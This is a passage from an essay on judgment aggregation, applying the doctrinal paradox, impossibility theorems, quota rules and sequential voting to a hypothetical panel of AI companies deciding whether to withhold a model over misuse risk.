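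A floor that everyone already accepts may be lenient. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose it because it fits the existing wording at all three companies, so it takes effect no earlier than the most permissive of their thresholds. No one could yet enforce a common floor, either. California's AI safety law, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a shared standard.

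For biological risk, the subject of p, they conclude that no defensible number exists yet. The companies' wording is closer here than for cyberattacks, since all three describe help to people with limited skills or resources, but the evidence is missing. For cyberattacks, the network simulation covers a whole attack, the UK's AI Security Institute has used it on several generations of models, and no model has mastered it. No biological test combines these advantages. Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning an attack. Anthropic's trials with human participants cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the twofold mark that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the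 results came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. There have also been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks to check an estimate against.

Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a future floor would need. Experts would have to estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and the model would have to help with the hard stages, which are obtaining materials, formulating the agent and delivering it. Those estimates don't exist yet, so labs A, B and C can agree on what p means and still disagree about whether it is true.

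### Who should set the thresholds

A panel of developers that writes its own premises also sets limits for its own products. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about this in autumn 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
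| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders, including both | +1.08 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds got the least support in the survey. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56). Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and fewer than 130 people answered the question about who should decide. The survey shows which arrangements such experts consider legitimate, but not which would produce better thresholds. Still, if its three founding labs wrote the standards by themselves, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start close to the option the experts liked least.

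### From findings to a decision

The experts did not agree on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be withheld. Their average response was 0.00, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to unreliable risk estimates. A panel that wants consistent verdicts still needs a rule linking its findings to its decision.

Google has a written rule for when a model's risk is acceptable. A model that reaches none of Google's thresholds poses an acceptable risk. A model that reaches a misuse threshold is acceptable for outside release if safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are secure enough. This rule has nearly the same form as the one on the lab panel, but a joint body could not copy it unchanged. Google states when a model is acceptable but doesn't state that every other model is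 unacceptable. Inside one company that may be obvious. On a panel, a lab could find the safeguards inadequate, vote for release and correctly claim that it had broken no rule, so the panel should write "if and only if". Google may also take into account that other public models are just as capable and less well protected. If all the labs on a panel did this, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to accept its own.

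Setting a limit for each risk does not settle how much total risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks usually accept or reject risks one at a time, while criteria for the overall risk are missing or implicit. Suppose the panel allows a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 1 in 1,000 each from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It estimates each at 0.8 in 1,000 and accepts all three. If the three risks are independent, the total is about 2.4 in 1,000. A member that thinks society should tolerate no more than 2 in 1,000 can consistently accept all three findings and reject the model.

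The total risk therefore needs its own proposition and its own limit. Anthropic promises to assess the overall risk as well as each threat, and to explain why the benefits justify the risks, but its policy sets no numerical limit for the total. Older industries sometimes add up weighted risks, or let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that such methods carry over easily to AI, because deaths, financial losses and violations of rights have no common unit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

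### A test for contradictions

Once the panel has its propositions and its rule, it can look for trouble by listing the *minimal inconsistent sets*. A set of this kind contains propositions that cannot all be true, though dropping any one of them removes the conflict. If the labs treat the connection rule as fixed, their agenda has six:

- {p, ¬p}, {q, ¬q} and {r, ¬r}, in which a proposition meets its own negation;
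- {r, ¬p} and {r, ¬q}, in which the panel withholds the model although one of the premises is false;
- {p, q, ¬r}, in which both premises are true and the panel releases the model.

Majority voting by an odd number of consistent labs can never produce the pair r and ¬q, which would withhold the model while finding that its safeguards hold. On a panel of three, a majority has at least two labs, so any two majorities share at least one. That lab would have to accept both r and ¬q, and no consistent lab does. The same reasoning works for any odd number n. Each majority has at least (n + 1)/2 labs, so the two propositions together receive at least n + 1 votes from n labs, and at least one lab must have voted for both.

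With three propositions, the majorities may have no lab in common. In the original table, p, q and ¬r each get two votes, although no lab accepts all three. The same happens with any minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions if each of the three labs rejects a different one and accepts the rest. Each lab is consistent, because dropping any one proposition removes the conflict, but the panel accepts the whole set. The same result holds for a larger odd panel if it splits into three blocs that vote as the three labs did and no bloc has a majority.

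This makes the test complete for an odd panel on which everyone answers every question. Majority voting is safe whatever the members think if all the sets are pairs. If even one set is larger, some combination of consistent views will produce a contradiction. The test doesn't measure how likely that combination is.

An even number of votes weakens the guarantee. Suppose a fourth lab joins, two labs accept p, q and r, and the other two reject p and r. If the chair breaks the ties one question at a time, the panel could accept r and reject p, which is a contradiction within a pair. An abstention on a panel of three can have the same effect. The panel can avoid this by requiring more than half of all members to support any finding, but it would then have to leave tied questions undecided.

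The test also helps in drafting questions. If the questions ask about levels on a single scale, every conflict is between two answers, such as accepting that a model "completes the attack in at least half of its runs" and denying that it "completes it in at least a tenth". A panel can therefore safely take a majority vote on each level. OpenAI's High threshold is riskier if members treat its two examples as the only ways to meet it and vote on each of them as well as on the threshold. "High", "doesn't automate whole attacks" and "doesn't automate the search for flaws and their exploitation" then can't all be true, although any two of them are compatible. The panel could call a model High even though a majority denied each of the possible grounds.

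### When members dispute the rule

So far the connection rule has been fixed. If the labs may vote on it, the rule "withhold if and only if p and q" becomes another proposition, c. The conflict {p, q, ¬r} then becomes {c, p, q, ¬r}, because a lab that rejects c can accept the other three. The harmless pairs {r, ¬p} and {r, ¬q} also gain c, becoming {c, r, ¬p} and {c, r, ¬q}, and as sets of three they are no longer harmless.

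Suppose lab B thinks that weak safeguards are enough to withhold a model whatever its capabilities, and so rejects the rule:

| | p: substantial help | q: safeguards can be bypassed | c: withhold if and only if p and q | r: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lab B | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lab C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | **no** | yes | **yes** | **yes** |

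The panel adopts the rule, finds that the model gives no substantial help and withholds it anyway. This could not have happened under a fixed rule, because any lab that voted to withhold the model would also have had to accept p, the claim that it gives substantial help.

Members may also misread c. In elementary logic, "r if and only if p and q" is true whenever both sides are false. On that reading, a lab that thinks the model harmless and wants to release it must accept the rule, even if it would prefer a stricter one for other models. This adds three conflicts, including {¬c, ¬p, ¬r}. A panel should instead treat c as a policy for all models, so that a lab can reject it while agreeing with its result in a particular case.

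The simplest remedy is to settle the rule first, preferably before a particular model is under review, and to require every member to apply it, including those who voted against it. Lab B would then have to vote for release, and the panel's findings would agree with its decision. If the rule were settled later, members who already knew how the labs judge p and q could choose the rule that gives the result they want. Settling the rule first brings back the shorter list of six sets, but that list still includes {p, q, ¬r}.

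## What no voting rule can guarantee

A panel that settles its connection rule in advance can still accept p, q and ¬r by majority vote. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no threshold or other formula can treat all members and all propositions alike and still give a complete and consistent result whatever the members think.

### The theorem and its proof

Let Jᵢ be the set of propositions that lab i accepts. A voting rule F turns the labs' sets J₁, …, Jₙ into one set J for the panel. The theorem has four conditions:

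- *Universal domain*: F gives a result for every profile (J₁, …, Jₙ) in which each Jᵢ is complete and consistent.
- *Collective rationality*: J is always complete and consistent too.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which views. For any reordering σ of the members, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J_σ(1), …, J_σ(n)).
- *Systematicity*: the same formula decides every proposition, using only the votes on that proposition. Write δᵢ(φ) = 1 if lab i accepts the proposition φ, and 0 if it doesn't. Then there is a single function f such that φ is in J exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1.

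No voting rule meets all four conditions if the group has at least two members and its agenda contains two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of each. The lab panel has such an agenda because the fixed connection rule makes r equivalent to "p and q". Simple majority voting on a panel with an odd number of members meets every condition except collective rationality.

The proof for three labs is short. Systematicity makes the verdict on a proposition depend only on which labs accept it, and anonymity means that the labs are interchangeable, so the verdict can depend only on the number of votes. In the original profile, lab A accepts p, q and r, lab B accepts only p, and lab C accepts only q. So p, q and ¬r get two votes each, and the panel must accept all three or none of them.

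- If two votes of three are enough, the panel accepts p, q and ¬r. This breaks the connection rule.
- If two votes are not enough, the panel rejects p, q and ¬r. To be complete, it must then accept ¬p, ¬q and r, so it withholds the model although both premises are false. This breaks the rule as well.

A larger odd panel can be built by adding labs in pairs, one that accepts p, q and r and one that rejects all three. Each pair adds one vote to p, one to q and one to ¬r, so the three still have equal support and the same argument applies. On an even panel, a tie on r is enough, because r and ¬r then have equal support and the panel must accept both or neither.

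The proof does not assume that more votes are better than fewer, so it also covers rules under which the minority wins. It covers higher thresholds too. If the panel required unanimity for every finding, it would accept neither p nor ¬p in this profile, and its verdict would be incomplete. Allowing for members who contradict themselves would not help either, because the rule would still have to work when every member is consistent.

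### Different standards for different propositions

Systematicity combines *independence*, which requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on members' judgements of that proposition, with *neutrality*, which requires the same standard for all propositions. Mongin objects that this combination ignores what the propositions mean, and he sees no good reason to impose it except that it makes proofs easier. An AI panel might reasonably want stronger support for "the safeguards hold" than for "the safeguards can be bypassed".

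Later theorists therefore kept independence and dropped neutrality. They also replaced anonymity with a much weaker condition, that no member is a *dictator* whose judgements always become the group's. They usually added *unanimity preservation*, meaning that the group accepts whatever every member accepts. Whether a rule can meet these conditions depends on how closely the agenda's propositions are linked. Dietrich and List proved that when the propositions are linked in certain ways, only dictatorships satisfy the other conditions. Dokow and Holzman proved that, for groups of three or more, a non-dictatorial rule exists whenever those links are absent. Nehring and Puppe had earlier found the corresponding result for *monotonic* rules, under which extra votes for a proposition never turn its acceptance into rejection.

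The theorems use two properties of agendas. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on it to any other, where each step may use other propositions on the agenda as extra assumptions. It is *even-number negatable* if some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of its members are negated. The lab agenda is even-number negatable because negating p and q turns {p, q, ¬r} into the consistent set {¬p, ¬q, ¬r}.

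| Demands on the rule, besides unanimity preservation | Agendas that leave only dictatorship | Labs, connection rule fixed | Labs also vote on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic and monotonic | Some minimal inconsistent set has three or more members | Only dictatorship | Only dictatorship |
| Systematic | The same, and even-number negatable | Only dictatorship | Only dictatorship |
| Independent and monotonic | Path-connected | Other rules exist | Only dictatorship |
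| Independent | Path-connected and even-number negatable | Other rules exist | Only dictatorship |

With a fixed connection rule, the lab agenda is not path-connected. One can infer r from p if q is also given, and p from r. But ¬p leads only to ¬r, and ¬r leads only to ¬p or ¬q. Because no chain of inferences runs from a negative finding back to a positive one, a rule that Mongin describes is possible. Under this rule, the group accepts p, q or r only if every member does, and otherwise accepts the negation. In the original profile, the labs would find that the model gives no substantial help (¬p), that its safeguards hold (¬q), and that it may be released (¬r).

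These verdicts are consistent, but any one lab can clear any model. Even if two labs found that a model helps with biological weapons and that its safeguards fail, the third, which might be the model's developer, could clear it alone.

Less extreme thresholds do not work. Suppose that p needs a votes, q needs b and r needs d. When p and q pass with the minimum votes, as few as a + b − 3 labs may accept both, and r must still pass, so d can be at most a + b − 3. Suppose instead that exactly d labs accept everything and the others reject everything. Then r passes, so p and q must pass too, and neither a nor b can exceed d. Together, these conditions mean that a, b and d must all be 3.

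If the connection rule were "withhold if p *or* q", the same reasoning would give the opposite thresholds. One vote would have to be enough to accept any of p, q or r, so any single lab could block a release. The connection rule determines whether the veto favours release or caution. A panel should know this before it adopts unanimity as the apparently safe choice. Nehring and Puppe proved that, on agendas like this one, any independent and monotonic rule that can produce every consistent set of verdicts gives at least one member a veto over at least one proposition.

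Putting the connection rule to a vote makes the problem worse. If the labs read the rule as in elementary logic, the last column of the table applies. If they instead treat it as a policy for all models, they can reach consistent verdicts without a dictator by requiring unanimity for p, q, r and the rule itself, but any one lab could then veto the rule as well as the findings.

Ranking models by danger, instead of passing or failing them, would not help either. Suppose three labs rank models X, Y and Z, from most to least dangerous, as X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. Majorities then find X more dangerous than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 extends this problem far beyond majority rule. It follows from the dictatorship theorem if one treats "X is more dangerous than Y" as a proposition. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) derives it this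 way in a study of vague language, where "perspectives" take the place of voters.

### Estimates on a scale

A panel might hope to avoid this problem by asking for numerical estimates. Suppose the labs estimate how many serious attacks people will attempt with a model each year (x), what share will succeed (y), and how many successful attacks there will be (z). They all agree that z = x × y.

| | x: attempts a year | y: share that succeed | z: successful attacks a year |
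|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Lab B | 150 | 2% | 3 |
| Lab C | 50 | 12% | 6 |
| Median | 100 | 10% | **6** |
| Average | 100 | 8% | **6.3** |

The panel's combined estimates don't satisfy z = xy, even though each lab's do. The median x times the median y is 10 successful attacks a year, while the median z is 6. With averages, the product is 8 and the average z is 6.3. With a limit of 7 successful attacks a year, the panel will release the model if it combines the labs' estimates of z directly, but withhold it if it combines their estimates of x and y separately and multiplies the results. Dietrich and List find the same mismatch when three experts estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP.

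Their Theorem 1 extends the impossibility to such questions. A member's judgement J is now a list of values, one for each quantity. Universal domain, collective rationality and anonymity carry over unchanged. Independence now requires the group's value for each quantity to depend only on the members' values for that quantity. There are two further conditions:

- *Pairwise neutrality*: suppose J wins when a subgroup C submits J and everyone else submits J′. Then J′ must win when C submits J′ and everyone else submits J.
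- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = J and one member switches to J, the result must still be J.

No rule meets all six conditions if some values for three or more quantities form a minimal inconsistent set. For example, any two of the values x = 100, y = 10% and z = 6 are compatible, but all three together are not. The test for yes/no agendas therefore works for numbers too. Earlier theorems about many-valued questions covered only quantities with highly structured connections. The new theorem applies whenever one quantity depends on two or more others in this way, as estimates of risk usually do.

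Familiar rules violate different conditions. The median and the average can both give inconsistent values, and the average also violates reinforcement monotonicity. If two labs estimate 10 and 20, the average is 15, but if the first lab moves to 15, the average rises to 17.5 instead of staying at 15. Choosing the consistent set of values closest to the members' estimates violates independence, and letting one lab decide violates anonymity. Dietrich and List consider independence and reinforcement monotonicity the most open to question. The panel's estimate of successful attacks should probably reflect what members think about attempts and success rates, but dropping independence can give members a reason to misreport their views.

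### What each way out costs

Under the theorems, a panel can choose which condition to give up. The table lists the choices for yes/no questions, with independence and neutrality on separate lines.

| Condition given up | What the panel does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Relies on members' views fitting a pattern | No protection when they don't |
| Anonymity | Lets one member or a chair decide | Other members lose influence |
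| Neutrality | Requires unanimity for "yes" or for "no" | One lab can decide against all the others |
| Independence | Decides some propositions in the light of others | May overrule a majority on a proposition |
| Completeness | Leaves contested questions open | May have no decision when it needs one |
| Consistency | Publishes the contradictory majorities | Findings cannot guide the developer |

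List and Pettit regard only the last of these as hopeless, because contradictory judgements cannot guide action. They also suggest a milder way of giving up anonymity. An appointed person could step in only when the majority verdicts conflict, and members could appeal if enough of them were dissatisfied. Company directors similarly keep a company's commitments coherent, but shareholders can revolt. On a panel of rival labs, the appointed person should come from outside, because otherwise one competitor would decide the verdicts on the models that divide the others.

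Universal domain is the most obviously appealing condition to give up. If the members' views happen to fit together, the panel can keep majority voting and give up nothing else.

### When the members line up

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes a pattern of judgments that guarantees consistent majority verdicts. The members' judgments are *unidimensionally aligned* if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. Supporters may be on the left for one proposition and on the right for another, but the order of the members must stay the same.

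The original profile has no such order. Lab A is alone in its verdict on r, lab B on q and lab C on p, so whichever lab is in the middle disagrees with both of the others on one proposition. Suppose lab C reads new test results before the vote and decides that the safeguards hold after all.

| | p: substantial help | q: safeguards can be bypassed | r: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | yes | yes | yes |
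| Lab B | yes | no | no |
| Lab C | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The order A, B, C now works for all three propositions, and the majority verdicts match those of lab B, the middle member. The majority always matches the middle member on an aligned panel with an odd number of members. On each question, the winning side contains more than half the members, all at one end of the order, so it must include the middle member. The panel's verdicts are therefore consistent because the middle member's are.

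Alignment doesn't show that the decision is right. If lab C had changed its mind about p instead, it would have agreed with lab A on everything. The profile would still have been aligned, but the panel would have withheld the model.

The pattern can also work when members disagree about the connection rule. In an example with five members, List places two supporters of q at one end and two supporters of p at the other. The outermost supporter of q rejects the connection rule and accepts r. The middle member rejects p, q and r but accepts the rule, and the majority verdicts are the same.

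On a panel with an even number of members, the majority accepts only what both members of the middle pair accept, and ties can remain. Breaking ties one question at a time can produce a contradiction, as it did on the panel of four labs. List points out that the chair can avoid this by siding with the same member of the middle pair on every tied question.

For aligned profiles, List proved that majority voting is also the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity while giving consistent verdicts that are complete apart from ties. But majority verdicts can be consistent without alignment. If two more labs joined the original panel and agreed with lab A on everything, p and q would each pass by four votes to one and r by three to two. These verdicts are consistent, though no ordering of the five labs satisfies alignment.

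Dietrich and List give a similar condition for numbers, *comonotonicity*. For any two members, one must give values at least as high as the other's for every quantity. In the earlier example, lab B expects more attempts than lab A but a lower success rate, so the condition fails. If labs that expected more attempts also expected higher success rates, the same lab would have the middle value for x, y and z. The medians would then be that lab's own figures, which are consistent.

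A panel can't make its members line up, but it should consider whether they are likely to when it decides if majority voting is worth the risk. Alignment is likely if the labs differ mainly in how cautious they are, so that the most cautious lab accepts every alarming finding. It is less likely if one lab worries about biology and another about security. After the vote, the panel doesn't need to look for a line, because it can check directly whether the majority verdicts conflict.

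### Whether discussion brings members into line

Discussion might produce this kind of structure even if it doesn't produce agreement. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested a related idea on preferences rather than on judgements about linked propositions. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic. On each issue, between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options.

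The researchers measured how close the rankings were to being *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Such rankings rule out the kind of majority cycle that the labs produced with models X, Y and Z. The measure, S, is the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line, so it equals 1 when everyone's rankings fit.

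| Public attention before the poll | Average change in S, all participants | Better informed afterwards | Less informed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 issues) | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate (3 issues) | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High (3 issues) | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The figures for better- and less-informed participants leave out three of the low-attention issues because the polls asked too few factual questions about them. Over all 13 issues, S rose by 0.101 on average. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. Participants came closer to agreeing on what divided them, but agreement on the best option did not generally increase, and by the researchers' measure it fell slightly.

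The New Haven poll also gives some evidence that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed tax sharing first, and the other half discussed the local airport first. In both halves, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came while that half was discussing it. But Rafiee Rad and Roy use computer simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* to argue that the usual view of discussion as a safeguard against cycles needs qualifying. List and Pettit are also cautious, and refer to Sunstein's work on how discussion can polarise a group.

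It is hard to say what this would mean for AI companies, partly because the participants were ordinary citizens with no product to defend. The companies have argued about model releases for years, so the issue resembles those on which discussion had little effect. But their experts are well informed, and S rose even on those issues among the better-informed participants.

A more basic difficulty in applying the polls to linked judgements is that agreeing on what divides the members may not be enough. Suppose the three labs realise they disagree only because they have different attackers in mind. Lab B imagines novices, who would gain a lot from the model but could not bypass its safeguards. Lab C imagines experts, who could bypass the safeguards but would gain little. Lab A imagines someone in between, who would gain a lot and could bypass the safeguards. Ordered by the attacker's skill,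 the labs are B, A, C, and on each premise those that accept it are on one side of the order and those that reject it are on the other. But only A, in the middle, accepts r, so the original profile and its contradiction remain. Here, rewording p and q to specify the same attacker would achieve more than further discussion of what divides the labs.

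## Methods for yes/no verdicts, tried on the same case

Even with carefully worded questions, the labs may split as they did in the original profile, where lab A accepts p, q and r, lab B accepts only p, and lab C accepts only q. A panel can avoid contradicting itself in several ways, but each overrules a majority, leaves a question open or gives some members more say than others.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

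The *premise-based procedure* has three steps:

1. The panel votes on p.
2. It votes on q.
3. It applies the connection rule to the two results and takes no vote on r.

Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the panel withholds the model. Its verdicts are consistent and complete, and the developer learns what the panel objects to. However, the panel overrules the two labs that would release the model.

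With two premises, at least one lab always agrees with a decision to withhold. With three or more, the panel can withhold a model that every member would release, as in the workers' decision about the guard. This risk grows with the number of conditions in the connection rule, so a panel with many premises has more reason to hesitate to use this procedure.

The *conclusion-based procedure* reverses the order of work:

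1. Each lab applies the connection rule to its own views on p and q.
2. The panel votes on r.
3. It announces that verdict and makes no finding on p or q.

Labs B and C now outvote lab A, and the panel releases the model. The decision matches most members' final view, but lab B relies on safeguards that lab C thinks are weak.

The difference would matter if the developer later removed the safeguards to make the model faster. Lab B would then have to change its vote, and the panel would favour withholding by two to one. A developer told only "release" would not know this. The panel could attach a condition to the release, or let each lab publish its own reasons, as judges do in separate opinions.

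List points out that both procedures violate systematicity, since each treats premises and conclusions differently. This matters little for a body whose charter already separates the two. The premise-based procedure suits a panel that rules regularly and has to tell developers what to fix. The conclusion-based procedure is better for a single decision on evidence the members can't publish.

### Which of the two people prefer

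In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, the psychologist Bonnefon tested whether people have firm opinions about which procedure is fairer. The 1,092 participants read about seven administrators deciding whether an employee had the right profile for a new position. Four of the seven thought she met the first of two criteria and four thought she met the second, but only two thought she met both. Participants then chose between one vote on the whole profile and separate votes on the two criteria.

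Bonnefon varied two details. The job was either one that many people wanted or one that nobody wanted, and the employee would have to accept the decision either way. The criteria were either easy to combine (young and trilingual) or hard to combine (young and very experienced in managing teams). The table shows the share of participants who preferred separate votes, which would give the employee the job.

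| | Criteria easy to combine | Criteria hard to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted job | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted job | 50% | 52% |

Participants generally found the single vote simpler, and how simple they found it affected their preference much more than either of these details did.

A second study, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), gave each participant the same pattern of votes twice. Of 260 people asked whether an employee was "competent and motivated", 61 per cent gave the answer that follows from separate votes, but only 45 per cent did when the wording was "incompetent and unmotivated". Another 244 people answered a version with "or", where a description is easier to accept under the single vote than under separate votes. Of these, 57 per cent accepted "competent or motivated" and 44 per cent accepted "incompetent or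 unmotivated". Everyone saw the positive wording first, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, suggests that people choose the procedure that avoids the mistake they fear most. On the lab panel, a member who fears releasing a dangerous model would want to vote on the premises, and one who fears blocking a harmless model would want to vote on r. Bonnefon's participants were members of the French public judging an employee, and AI experts may behave differently. The labs should still settle both the procedure and the connection rule before any model is under review.

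They should also write down the steps of the premise-based procedure, because Bonnefon found while preparing the experiments that many people couldn't apply it correctly when asked to. Some evidence suggests that the procedure is worth the effort. Bonnefon cites research in which juries that discussed the facts before the verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied. In an experiment with mock juries, even members who disagreed with the final decision were happier with it if the group had started from the facts. But these findings are about how a group deliberates, and a panel could discuss the premises first and still vote only on r.

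### Ruling in sequence

If the evidence arrives in stages, a panel may have to rule on its questions one at a time. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, describes a procedure in which earlier verdicts bind later ones:

1. The panel fixes the order of the questions.
2. At each question, it checks whether its earlier verdicts and the connection rule already imply an answer.
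3. If they do, it adopts that answer. If they don't, it votes, and the result binds it from then on.

The panel can never contradict itself this way, but the result may depend on the order. There are six possible orders for the three labs.

| Order of questions | Decided by vote | Implied by earlier verdicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r or q, p, r | p: yes; q: yes | r: yes | Withhold |
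| r, p, q or p, r, q | r: no; p: yes | q: no | Release |
| r, q, p or q, r, p | r: no; q: yes | p: no | Release |

The panel overrules the majority on whichever question it takes last. If it takes p and q first, the procedure is the same as the premise-based one. If it takes r first and then p, it decides to release the model, finds that the model gives substantial help, and must therefore find that the safeguards hold, although two of the three labs believe they don't.

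*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives the example of a government that first votes for action against another country, then agrees that only weapons of mass destruction could justify that action, and so has to conclude that the country has them. Dietrich and List find this order more disturbing than the reverse, because a judgement about what to do determines a judgement of fact. An AI panel has the same reason to leave r until last.

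Leaving the conclusion until last can also force a decision that every member opposes. In an example that List adapts from Pettit, a government of three considers increasing spending on education, health and defence. Each member supports two of the increases, and all agree that the government can afford only two without raising taxes. If they reject a tax rise first, they approve two of the increases and must refuse the third. If they vote on spending first, all three increases pass by two to one, and they must raise taxes, which all three members oppose.

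List proved that the order of the questions can reverse a verdict only if the group's majority verdicts on the separate questions contradict each other, so a panel whose majority verdicts are consistent can take its questions in any order. A panel that asks each lab for its views on every question at the start can check whether a different order would have changed the result.

#### Precedent

List gives several reasons why a group might let earlier verdicts bind it. The law may require it to follow precedent, it may lose credibility if it breaks a commitment, or a decision may be too hard to reverse. The earlier questions may also be logically prior to the later ones, as p and q are to r. For AI, the difficulty of reversal depends on the type of release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, so a panel shouldn't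 release a downloadable model before ruling on the premises.

Precedent can also turn a single awkward case into a lasting mistake. Suppose the panel takes its questions in the order r, p, q and finds, by implication, that the safeguards hold. It then considers a more capable model with the same safeguards. All three labs agree that this model gives substantial help, and labs A and C still think that the safeguards can be bypassed. Both would therefore withhold the model, and majorities on both premises support them, so there is no dilemma. But the panel's earlier finding on the safeguards forces it to release the model.

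To prevent this, the panel should record which findings it voted on and which it only derived, and treat only the voted ones as binding in later cases.

#### Reopening a verdict

List also mentions the opposite rule, under which the latest vote stands and the group revises its earlier verdicts to fit. If the labs voted on p, q and then r, they would release the model and have to withdraw p or q, but the rule doesn't specify which one. They could withdraw whichever finding had the narrower majority, but here both passed by two to one.

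New evidence about a finding is a better reason to reopen it. If new tests convince lab C that the safeguards hold, the panel votes again on q and rejects it by two to one. r then no longer follows, so the panel releases the model. A lab that merely dislikes the decision would have no right to a second vote on the premises.

### Requiring more than a majority

A *quota rule* accepts a proposition if at least a set number of members accept it. Dietrich and List proved that using the same quota for every proposition guarantees consistency exactly when the quota exceeds (k − 1)/k of the members, where k is the size of the agenda's largest minimal inconsistent set.

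Such a quota works because it stops the panel from accepting all k propositions in an inconsistent set. If the panel did accept them all, fewer than 1/k of the members would reject each one, so the members who reject at least one would make up less than the whole panel. At least one member would then accept all k, which no consistent member does.

For a rule of the form "withhold if and only if every premise holds", k is one more than the number of premises.

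| Number of premises | k | Quota must be above | Votes needed on a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 4/5 | 8 |

On a panel of three, "above two-thirds" means all three members, so in the original profile the panel decides nothing.

Different propositions may have different quotas. Dietrich and List's general condition is that the quotas in every minimal inconsistent set must add up to more than n(k − 1), where n is the size of the panel and k is now the size of that set. With nine labs, the quotas for p, q and ¬r must therefore total at least 19. The panel could accept p and q by simple majorities of five and require all nine votes to clear a model for release (¬r), which makes it hard to clear a model. It could instead require seven votes for each premise and five to clear the model. Five votes are enough for r, ¬p and ¬q in either case,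 so the second arrangement settles r by a simple majority and only makes it harder to accept p or q by a direct vote.

#### The default when nothing passes

The first of these arrangements and a single quota above (k − 1)/k can both leave r undecided, but a developer still needs to know whether it may release its model. The panel therefore needs a default, such as "withhold unless we clear the model" or "release unless we find against it." Under a single quota, the original three labs neither clear the model nor find against it, so the default alone decides whether it is released.

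A badly written default can bring the contradiction back. Suppose that five of nine labs accept both premises, two accept only p, and two accept only q. With a quota of seven, p and q pass with seven votes each, but r gets five votes and ¬r gets four, so neither passes. If the default is release, the panel releases the model despite having accepted both premises. The panel should first adopt whatever follows from its findings, and use the default only for questions that are still open. Adding what follows from consistent findings can't make them inconsistent.

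The choice of default also determines who benefits from deadlock. With a quota of seven out of nine, any three labs can keep a question open. If the default is to withhold, three rivals can block a competitor's model by refusing to clear it, which would add to the panel's antitrust problem. If the default is to release, three labs with similar products can protect one another. For a model that people can download, withholding is the safer default, because the panel can lift the hold later. The case for withholding is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, especially if delay also does harm, such as keeping a useful security tool from defenders.

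A deadline would limit the harm either way. The European Data Protection Board lowers its quota from two-thirds to a simple majority when the deadline passes, which is safe if it votes on a single text. A panel that votes on each question separately would risk contradicting itself under this rule, so it should switch to the premise-based procedure at the deadline instead.

#### When everyone must agree

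Unanimity is the highest possible quota. It always produces consistent verdicts, and the panel automatically accepts everything that follows from its findings. But List warns that unanimity gives every member a veto and makes stalemate likely.

Many AI releases already depend on something similar, according to *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026). Before a high-stakes release, a model must pass several checks, and failing one critical check can block it. Choo and colleagues ask whether a developer could satisfy everyone by mixing options, for example by sending 90 per cent of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10 per cent to a very robust one.

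In their model, each stakeholder i gives every option j a score uᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 and has a minimum standard τᵢ. If the developer uses option j for a share xⱼ of requests, stakeholder i accepts the mix exactly when

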